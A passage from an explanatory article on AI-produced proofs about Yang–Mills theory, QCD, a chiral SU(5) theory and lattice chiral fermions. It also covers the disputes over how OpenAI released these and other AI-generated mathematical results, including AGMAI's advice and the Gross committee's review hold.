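which is positive. With m = 1 and λ = 2, for example, it is 5. The quarks therefore change the weight of each gauge field without making it negative or complex, and the gauge field still has an ordinary probability distribution.

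The determinant is also harder to handle because it depends on the whole gauge field at once. In pure Yang–Mills theory on the lattice, each term in the action involves one small square. Changing the matrix on a single edge affects only the terms for the squares that contain that edge, but it can change every eigenvalue of D. This is a problem for renormalization, which relies on treating distant regions almost separately. The usual solution is to integrate out the quarks in stages along with the gauge field. Each stage removes only the short-distance part of the quark field, whose influence fades quickly with distance.

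Quarks also weaken asymptotic freedom. With six types of quark, b falls from 11 to 7, so halving the lattice spacing raises 1/α by about 0.77 instead of 1.2. The sum of the errors at successive scales is larger but still finite.

Reflection positivity is less of a problem. Osterwalder and Erhard Seiler proved in 1978 that Wilson's lattice keeps this property when it includes quarks.

OpenAI's model finished its QCD proof nine days after the proof for pure Yang–Mills theory. The model probably reused much of the first construction, though nobody outside OpenAI has published an analysis of how the proofs are related. The committee labelled the QCD material unassessed when releasing it, and had not published an assessment by 25 November.

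### A larger group for the Standard Model

OpenAI describes the third theory as a unified completion of the Standard Model. 字母榜 (2026), in *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?*, calls it a grand unified theory, in which the strong, weak and hypercharge forces are parts of a single force. Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed the first such theory, based on the group SU(5), in 1974.

SU(5) has 24 gauge fields. Twelve are from the Standard Model (eight for the strong force, three for the weak force and one for hypercharge), and the other twelve are new. Hypercharge is part of a non-commuting group in SU(5). With three generations of matter and no Higgs field, b is 55/3 − 4, or about 14.3, so the theory is asymptotically free and avoids the problem that hypercharge causes in the Standard Model.

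One generation of matter, such as the up and down quarks, the electron and its neutrino, fits into two families of SU(5), with ten and five members. To count them we describe each right-handed particle by its left-handed antiparticle. In units of one sixth, the hypercharges are:

| Family | Members and their hypercharges | Sum of cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | Six with 1, three with −4, one with 6 | 6 − 192 + 216 = 30 |
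| Five | Three with 2, two with −3 | 24 − 54 = −30 |

The last column matters because quantum effects can break gauge symmetry in a theory that treats left- and right-handed particles differently. Physicists call this an anomaly. For a U(1) force, the anomaly is proportional to the sum of the cubes of the charges. Either family alone would be inconsistent, but their contributions cancel. They also cancel for the whole of SU(5).

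A further difficulty with a theory of this kind, called a chiral gauge theory, is that the weight of a gauge field is generally a complex number. The pairing of eigenvalues that made the weight positive in QCD needs a right-handed partner for every left-handed particle, and a chiral theory lacks these partners. The theory can still satisfy reflection positivity, which is a condition on averages, so complex weights don't prevent it from existing. But a proof can no longer treat the gauge field as random in the ordinary sense, as most methods for bounding errors do.

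### The missing Higgs field

A critic objected to the word "completion" on the day the committee released the SU(5) material. The critic, whom theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, had looked through the material and wrote that the theory has no Higgs field and no account of how its symmetry breaks, so it "definitely has nothing to do with the Standard Model". The critic also called OpenAI's description fraudulent.

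In a standard SU(5) theory, two Higgs fields break the symmetry in separate steps. The first makes the twelve new gauge fields extremely heavy and leaves the Standard Model's twelve massless. The second, at a much lower energy, gives masses to the W and Z bosons (about 80 and 91 GeV), which carry the weak force. Without these steps, all 24 gauge fields start out alike. The SU(5) force would grow stronger at large distances, as the strong force does, and there would be no obvious reason for electromagnetism to be a separate force or for light to travel freely across space.

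If the critic has described the theory correctly, this is a serious objection. A completion must agree with the Standard Model at ordinary energies, and proving that an SU(5) theory exists doesn't show that. A strong force can sometimes break a symmetry without a Higgs field, so the lack of one doesn't rule out a completion, but someone would have to show that this happens here and produces the right particles. The argument doesn't support the accusation of fraud. An existence proof for any interacting chiral gauge theory in four dimensions would be a major result, even if its only connection to the Standard Model were a suitable group and suitable matter.

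Even a full SU(5) theory might not describe nature. The new gauge fields can turn quarks into electrons or their antiparticles, so protons should eventually decay. Experiments have found no such decays and put the proton's lifetime above 10^34 years for one of the main predicted kinds, which rules out the simplest SU(5) model. The measured force strengths do not quite fit that model either. With the one-loop formula, the hypercharge and weak forces (in the normalization SU(5) requires) become equal at about 10^13 GeV, where 1/α is about 42 for both but about 37 for the strong force.

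Douglas and colleagues marked every item in the 25 November release as unassessed, attached the problems they already knew of, and said assessments would follow when ready. Until an assessment of the SU(5) theory appears, it is safest to describe the third result as a proof about a chiral SU(5) theory and to treat the question of whether that theory completes the Standard Model as undecided.

### A lattice definition of the Standard Model itself

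On 15 November OpenAI published *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, a guest post by Nathaniel Craig. The technical paper behind it is *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig 2026). Craig's result and the October result are easy to confuse because both concern chiral theories and use SU(5), but Craig's is about a lattice whose spacing stays above zero.

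He starts with the unwanted partner that appears when we put a left-handed particle on a lattice. On a lattice with spacing a, the natural formula for a derivative multiplies a wave with momentum p by sin(ap)/a. This factor is zero at p = 0, as it should be for a massless particle, but also at p = π/a. In four dimensions each component of the momentum can be 0 or π/a, so one particle becomes sixteen.

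Wilson added a term that makes the extra fifteen heavy. It also mixes left-handed and right-handed particles, which is acceptable for QCD but not for the weak force. Narayanan and Neuberger's overlap operator replaces the eigenvalues of a matrix related to Wilson's operator with their signs, +1 or −1. For a particle with no forces acting on it, the values are:

| Components of momentum equal to π/a | Number of particles | Natural formula | Wilson | Overlap |
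|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2/a | 2/a |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 4/a | 2/a |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 6/a | 2/a |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 8/a | 2/a |

Both methods keep the particle in the first row massless and give the others masses that grow without limit as a shrinks. But the overlap operator also has an exact symmetry that separates left-handed from right-handed particles, even when a is not zero.

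However, this separation depends on the gauge field U. Each U has its own space of allowed left-handed fields, and the path integral over that space has an undetermined phase, a complex number of absolute value 1. We have to choose the phase for every U so that it varies smoothly, respects gauge symmetry and depends only very weakly on distant parts of the lattice.

We can't simply pick a phase for one gauge field and carry it along to the others, because the allowed space of fields can return from a closed loop of gauge fields with a different phase. An electron's spin behaves similarly. If the spin points toward the equator of a globe and we turn it slowly once around the equator, it ends up pointing in its original direction, but its quantum state has been multiplied by −1 (leaving out the part of the phase that depends on energy and time). A consistent choice of phase for the gauge fields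 needs a correction that cancels the discrepancy for every possible loop.

Martin Lüscher found such a correction for U(1) theories. He shrank each gauge field to zero and used the phases along the way. The method works only for "admissible" fields, whose field strength is small enough to keep the signs in the overlap operator well defined. In a U(1) theory, shrinking an admissible field keeps it admissible, because halving the gauge field halves its field strength.

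For non-commuting groups, shrinking the gauge field can increase the field strength, so the path can leave the set of admissible fields. Suppose that in some units the derivative part of the field strength is 5 and the commutator part is −4.9, for a total of 0.1. If we halve the gauge field, the derivative part becomes 2.5, but the commutator part, which is quadratic, becomes −1.225. The field strength is now 1.275, more than twelve times as large as before.

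### Comparing finer and finer lattices

Craig avoids shrinking the field. He begins with SU(5) and the families of ten and five, and proceeds roughly as follows:

1. He builds a smooth gauge field from the matrices on the edges of the original lattice.
2. He samples this smooth field on lattices with spacings a/3, a/9 and so on.
3. He compares the allowed left-handed fields on each lattice with those on the next finer one. This requires a continuous path between two operators, and he proves that no eigenvalue crosses zero along the way, so the signs never jump.
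4. He adds up the corrections from all the comparisons.

Most of the sum cancels. Let Ω₀ be the phase discrepancy around a very small loop on the original lattice, and let Ω₁, Ω₂, … be the discrepancies on the finer lattices. The first comparison accounts for Ω₀ − Ω₁ and the second for Ω₁ − Ω₂, so the total after N comparisons is Ω₀ − Ω_N. The cancellation between the ten and the five makes Ω_N go to zero as the lattices get finer, so the full sum is exactly Ω₀, the discrepancy we need to correct.

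Large loops need a separate argument, because a phase can be wrong around a large loop even if it is right around every small one. Craig handles them with an auxiliary gauge field and pairs of particles whose phases cancel. He then restricts SU(5) to the group of the Standard Model. Nobody knows which of four possible global forms that group has, because all four give the same results in perturbation theory. The construction covers all of them.

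Earlier results were more limited. Daisuke Kadoh and Yoshio Kikukawa had constructed a suitable integral for the electroweak part of the Standard Model, but only when the lattice has no hypercharge magnetic flux. Kikukawa had proposed one for a larger group, Spin(10), but had not proved that it is smooth and local for all admissible fields. According to Newsroom America, Craig had his own strategy but could not prove that it worked in every case he needed, and at that point GPT-6 Astra took over much of the work.

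SU(5) is the gauge group of the theory in OpenAI's October theorem, with all 24 gauge fields, whereas Craig uses it as a convenient setting for his proof and ends with only the twelve gauge fields of the Standard Model. He refines the lattice only to fix the phase, while the physical spacing stays at a. He does not construct a continuum theory or verify the axioms for one, and he calls the result a candidate definition.

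The Standard Model needs a completion only for a continuum theorem. For practical purposes, a lattice with nonzero spacing may be enough, because it could be fine enough to describe physics up to the energies where gravity matters without coming near the 10^41 GeV at which hypercharge causes trouble.

On 3 November, Witten (2026) proposed a simpler variant in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*. He too extends the lattice gauge field smoothly over the continuum, but couples it to matter fields defined in the continuum instead of on the lattice. Hsu had recently suggested the same variant. It works in any number of dimensions and for any matter whose anomalies cancel.

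Witten notes that a computer could carry out the calculation in principle, but not with the random sampling that works for QCD, because the weights are not positive. Suppose the complex weights on a small lattice mostly cancel, so that their average is 1/1,000 of their typical size. Measuring that average to within 10% requires an error of at most 1/10,000 of the typical size, which takes about 10^8 samples. The average typically shrinks exponentially with volume, so on a lattice with twice the volume it would be about 1/1,000,000, and the same relative accuracy would take about 10^14 samples. Researchers would need another way to do the calculation before they could use either definition to predict a particle's mass.

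## How the results were released for others to examine

OpenAI's announcement on 26 October was its third large release of mathematical results in seven weeks. The first, on 8 September, started a dispute over credit. The second, on 6 October, contained so many manuscripts that mathematicians complained they could not keep up. For the third, OpenAI asked outside experts how to publish each result and made a different plan for each.

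### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The September result was about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of another million-dollar Clay problem. OpenAI's model proved that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach unbounded speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Clay problems, and it set its newest internal model to work on all the open ones. The model's agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first one started, and the Lean version took another 17 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

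The rumours turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had proved a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI contacted them after finishing its own proof. It says it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and that it offered to publish at the same time and recognize their priority in a joint announcement.

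Buckmaster and Alpöge say OpenAI treated them badly in the private talks that followed. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher at the centre of the dispute, denied trying to take credit away from Alpöge and apologized for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

Outsiders can't easily judge what happened in those talks, but the dispute exposed some problems that exist regardless. A company with enough computing power can hear that other people are close to a solution and produce its own within a week. Credit then depends heavily on the order of events, for which outsiders have little evidence beyond the company's word.

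Mathematicians also use OpenAI's products for their own research. The company wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public. It could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely.

### An independent group of advisers

About a week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* described it as a sign that many mathematicians are increasingly alarmed.

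OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to form an independent group instead and invited others to join. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. They advise any AI company but have no power over what it does with the advice. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) wrote that the members take no money and, apart from ordinary confidentiality, have signed nothing that restricts what they say in public.

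On 21 September, the day the group became public, OpenAI's Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) disclosed that the new model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI did not publish the solutions. AGMAI asked mathematicians what the company should do with them and received more than 600 replies in about a week.

AGMAI begins *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outside researchers cannot use. Nearly all the rest of its advice is about how to publish the results of such tests, which suggests that AGMAI did not expect the companies to agree.

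If a mathematician fully understands a proof, AGMAI wants that person to follow the usual customs of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks about it. If nobody understands the proof yet, AGMAI wants the company to publish it as soon as possible, search the literature for earlier versions of its ideas, and cite them even if the model found the ideas independently. It also wants the company to pay for the work of understanding the proof but not to direct that work. AGMAI did not want to distribute the money itself and left that to existing non-profit institutions.

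### The release of 6 October

A week later, OpenAI published its results on 372 problems. It wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice, and the release reflected that advice in several respects.

| AGMAI's advice of 29 September | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was still exploring ones hosted by the community |
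| For each result, give the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, and the time and cost | Did not name the model; gave prompts and summaries for ten proofs and an average for computing time |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Published Lean proofs for 42% of the problems |
| Disclose how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on about 4,000 attempted problems |
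| Fund the work of understanding the results | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes |
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Continued, and called such tests important |

OpenAI also set rules for revising the manuscripts, so that it could repair a faulty one without removing it. Three needed more than a repair and had been withdrawn by 16 October, when the repository listed 719 manuscripts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). That small share is a poor guide to how many manuscripts contain errors, because mathematicians could not have read most of them in ten days.

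The Association for Human Mathematics, which campaigns for mathematics centred on human understanding, rejected the whole exercise. In its response of 7 October, included in *Statements* (2026), it called publishing over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It also objected that OpenAI had claimed AGMAI's support while ignoring AGMAI's first request. This objection seems fair, since OpenAI's post defended continued testing on internal models.

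OpenAI could not meet this objection without giving up the research. The complaints about volume and the lack of human explanation were easier to act on. On 26 October, OpenAI announced three results instead of several hundred, after consulting specialists on each one.

### Three plans for three results

OpenAI called these specialists "shepherds" and asked them to organize groups to study the results, an approach it described as an experiment. The table shows the main ways the shepherds' advice differed by subject.

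| | Local smoothing | ETH | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided on release | OpenAI, on experts' advice | OpenAI, on experts' advice | The committee chaired by David Gross |
| Public within a day of the announcement | Manuscript and Lean proof | Manuscript and Lean proof | Neither |
| Public later | | | First files on 10 November, the rest on 25 November |
| Who explains the result | Anyone who wants to | A group organized by Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams, and anyone else | The committee and experts it recruits |
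| Academic credit | OpenAI seeks none | OpenAI seeks none | OpenAI seeks none; the committee also reviews the credit given to earlier work |

For local smoothing, 杨 reported that the experts advised OpenAI to publish the model's output directly, as it had on 6 October. There was no organized group, and analysts were free to arrange the work among themselves. This plan is the closest to AGMAI's advice to release results early and let understanding develop without direction from a company.

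The same access rule applied to the ETH result, but OpenAI also chose organizers. For the physics result, OpenAI gave up the decision about release as well. This reduced OpenAI's control, but it also meant that only five people could see the evidence for a public claim.

Some researchers objected to having shepherds at all. *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of interviews by the American site The Verge, reported that many of them wanted the whole community to focus on checking the results. They asked why OpenAI had added a barrier by selecting experts to oversee the process. The interviewees took the results seriously, but uneven access made the results hard to judge. Brendan Hassett, a mathematician at Brown University, thought the local smoothing result looked well supported, but said he had not checked the Lean proof.

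OpenAI called the manuscripts "raw research data", which helps to explain the shepherds' role. A mathematician who signs a paper is expected to understand the argument and answer for its mistakes, and no one at OpenAI was offering to do that for these manuscripts. Calling them data made this clear and left other people to explain them, much as a telescope team might publish its images for others to analyse.

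The comparison is imperfect because a manuscript, unlike a telescope image, already contains an argument, often one that uses other people's ideas, and so needs citations. AGMAI had asked companies to do as much of the citation work as their models allow before publishing. Physicists later found that OpenAI had not done enough.

### The open letter about ETH

Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to organize an open examination of the disproof of ETH. Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed the hypothesis, and Williams had spent much of his career on the connection between faster SAT algorithms and circuit lower bounds. All three are unpaid and have signed no non-disclosure agreements, so they can publish whatever they find, including criticism of OpenAI.

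They also wrote an open letter explaining their role. According to 张, they asked readers not to treat their involvement as certification of the claim. They wrote that a result this important needs careful, independent scrutiny, and that others must be able to reconstruct, challenge and build on it.

This was a sensible precaution. Readers who see that the inventors of ETH are studying its disproof may easily conclude that the inventors have endorsed it. On 26 October they had hardly had time to do so, because the ETH manuscript was at most ten days old.

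The letter also suited the checking that the ETH result required. Lean had verified the proof, and any competent complexity theorist could confirm that the formal statement was the right one, so an official verdict from three people was unnecessary. An organized group would be more useful explaining why the algorithm works and finding out how far its ideas extend.

There was more reason to ask for a verdict on the physics result, because quantum Yang–Mills theory had no standard formal definition and someone had to decide what a theorem about it must contain to count. The Gross committee took on that job and published its conclusion.

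### Credit and money

OpenAI decided not to seek academic credit for the three results. People who explain, simplify or extend the proofs can therefore publish their work without listing the company as an author. OpenAI had said in September that it did not intend to claim the Clay prize for Navier–Stokes.

This removes one likely source of conflict, but OpenAI still gets plenty of recognition. Xiangyu Wang's exposition for analysts is called *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture*, and the Gross committee put "Proof by OpenAI" in the heading of its statements. This publicity is probably worth more to a company that sells access to AI models than authorship of a journal article.

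Giving up authorship also does nothing for the people whose earlier ideas a model has used, who need to be properly cited. Nor does it settle who was first. OpenAI dates its Yang–Mills proof to 9 September, but nobody outside the company could inspect any of it until two months later. The dates matter because Alpöge, one of the two mathematicians in the Navier–Stokes dispute, has also worked on Yang–Mills theory.

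On 15 October, before OpenAI announced the results, the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics and science, launched a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with the rapid rise of AI in their field. OpenAI pledged $5 million of this, and the other partners were Anthropic and the foundation itself. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) linked the pledge to the complaints of the previous weeks.

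The arrangement fits AGMAI's advice fairly well, because the Simons Foundation is an existing non-profit with experience of awarding grants. The amount is modest, however, given that OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on computing for Navier–Stokes alone. Divided among the 719 manuscripts in the October repository, the whole $15 million would come to about $21,000 each, or a few months of a young researcher's salary. The total also includes resources other than money, according to EconoTimes. The effort is for mathematicians, so it may not do much for the physicists who have to read a 1,147-page manuscript on Yang–Mills theory.

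### The dispute over the physics material

Gross and his four colleagues had not expected OpenAI's claim or asked to see it. In their first statement, they said they should check it carefully before distributing it. The statement appeared on the website of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, where Gross works.

AGMAI asked for immediate release, and theHigherGeometer was quoting its request on Mastodon by the morning of 27 October. AGMAI expressed great respect for the physicists but argued that understanding should develop in the open, with the same access for everyone. OpenAI had said the delay was because the Lean formalization was unfinished. OpenAI now said it was complete, so AGMAI concluded there was "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further".

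The disagreement divided Arthur Jaffe, a member of the committee, and Edward Witten, a member of AGMAI, who had written the official Clay description of the Yang–Mills problem together.

The committee's second statement, on 3 November, was a progress report. Douglas and colleagues hoped to release the Lean proof of pure Yang–Mills theory the following week. They promised a full day's notice before any release and attached the committee's rules and procedures. Two days later, Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, described the committee as under pressure from mathematicians. The long natural-language manuscript would still have to wait under the committee's new timetable.

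The first Lean files came out on 10 November, along with the committee's favourable assessment of pure Yang–Mills theory, which was probably the subject of its third statement. But the files were incomplete, and the QCD and SU(5) material was still private. The committee had only partly answered one of AGMAI's complaints and had not yet publicly defended the hold.

That came in the fourth statement, on 25 November. Douglas and colleagues acknowledged good arguments on both sides and described the hold as "a judgment call". They then made a case for holding such material for "a short, fixed period" before release:

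- Lean can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but people have to determine whether it proves the announced theorem. In this case the first formal theorem was too weak, and the committee had to devise stronger tests.
- The submission did not properly credit the earlier work behind its construction.
- A short hold would let a group publish the material together with an account of what it establishes.
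- The preprint site arXiv already holds papers for a few days while moderators look at them, and the committee's questions are harder than the moderators'.

The first point is a good answer to AGMAI. A finished Lean proof was a reason to release only if the formal statement was right, and that statement turned out to need work. Someone who downloaded the original files on 26 October and saw Lean accept them could have thought this showed more than it did.

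But this is also an argument for publishing the files at once, with a clear warning that they were unassessed, and asking other experts to help look for weaknesses. More readers might have found the problem sooner. They might also have raised a confusing mixture of good and bad objections for the committee to sort through.

The comparison with arXiv is weaker because arXiv's moderators do not normally check whether a proof is correct, and an author whose paper is delayed can post it elsewhere. Outsiders waited 15 days for the first physics files and 30 for the rest, and had no other source.

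The hold also began too late to keep a premature claim from the public, because OpenAI had already announced on 26 October that the theories exist, and newspapers had reported it. If the purpose is to publish evidence with an explanation of what it establishes, the announcement should wait for that explanation too.

The committee eventually changed course for a different reason. Its members still thought it was valuable to check material before release, but they wrote that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. They want physicists to discuss the question openly, preferably through a professional society. Until that happens, they will not delay any releases. On 25 November they released all the remaining material as they had received it, including the problems they already knew of, and said they would do the same with anything that arrived later.

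This settled the immediate dispute largely in AGMAI's favour, but the general question remains open. A professional society could still recommend a hold of, say, two weeks. A fixed limit would at least avoid the uncertainty of early November, when outsiders knew only what the committee hoped the date would be.

The committee also wanted a policy it could apply to anyone. It had offered to look at other work on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory, and several people had sent submissions. They keep control of their work and can publish it whenever they like. The committee will review submissions as time permits, without promising to review them all, and will publish its assessment of each one it reviews. It plans to recruit more experts and hold meetings, first for an extended group and eventually for the wider community.

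The treatment is not quite equal, because OpenAI's submission had five prominent readers from the start, while later submissions have to join a queue. A small team with a correct proof could wait a long time for the same attention. But if AI systems can produce thousand-page manuscripts in a few weeks, reviewing everything would be a huge burden for five people.

### What outsiders did with early and late access

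The committee's hold accounts for less than half of the total delay. The table gives the number of days between the dates in OpenAI's chronology and the public releases.

| Result | From first proof to announcement | From announcement to full release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing | 8 | At most 1 | 8 or 9 |
| ETH | 10 | At most 1 | 10 or 11 |
| Pure Yang–Mills theory | 47 | 30 | 77 |
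| QCD | 38 | 30 | 68 |

OpenAI had the Yang–Mills proof for 47 days before announcing it, and spent 37 of them getting a complete Lean version. AGMAI had advised companies that if formalization would cause an unacceptable delay, they should publish first, with a clear note about what Lean had and had not checked. Its advice was for mathematics in general and gave no number of days, but 37 would be a long wait by the standard of the other two results.

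Early access produced results quickly for ETH. Szeider checked the formal statement within a day. Two simpler proofs were public by 28 October, and within a month researchers had applied the new algorithms to other problems and begun repairing the lower bounds that depended on ETH. Much of this work did not need an official group. Anthropic's independent disproof also helped by giving readers a second explanation of a similar method.

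For local smoothing, the first substantial extension took nine days. Other analysts wrote an exposition of the proof and generalized one of its technical steps. No one seems to have publicly checked the formal statement yet. Researchers usually get little attention for confirming that a definition is correct, whereas a new theorem can make their reputation. An organizer could have assigned someone to check the statement, which is a small argument for having one.

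The physics committee did the equivalent check thoroughly, and the stronger tests it devised are the clearest benefit of the hold. Meanwhile, outsiders could not look for the source of the construction, compare it with other attempts or study the SU(5) theory. The objection about the missing Higgs field had not been discussed publicly during the month of private review, and it came on the day outsiders received the SU(5) material.

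The release plans account for only part of the difference. The physics manuscript is also many times longer than the ETH one, and few people have the background to read it. Physicists would probably have needed months to understand it even if OpenAI had published everything in September, but they could have started eleven weeks earlier.
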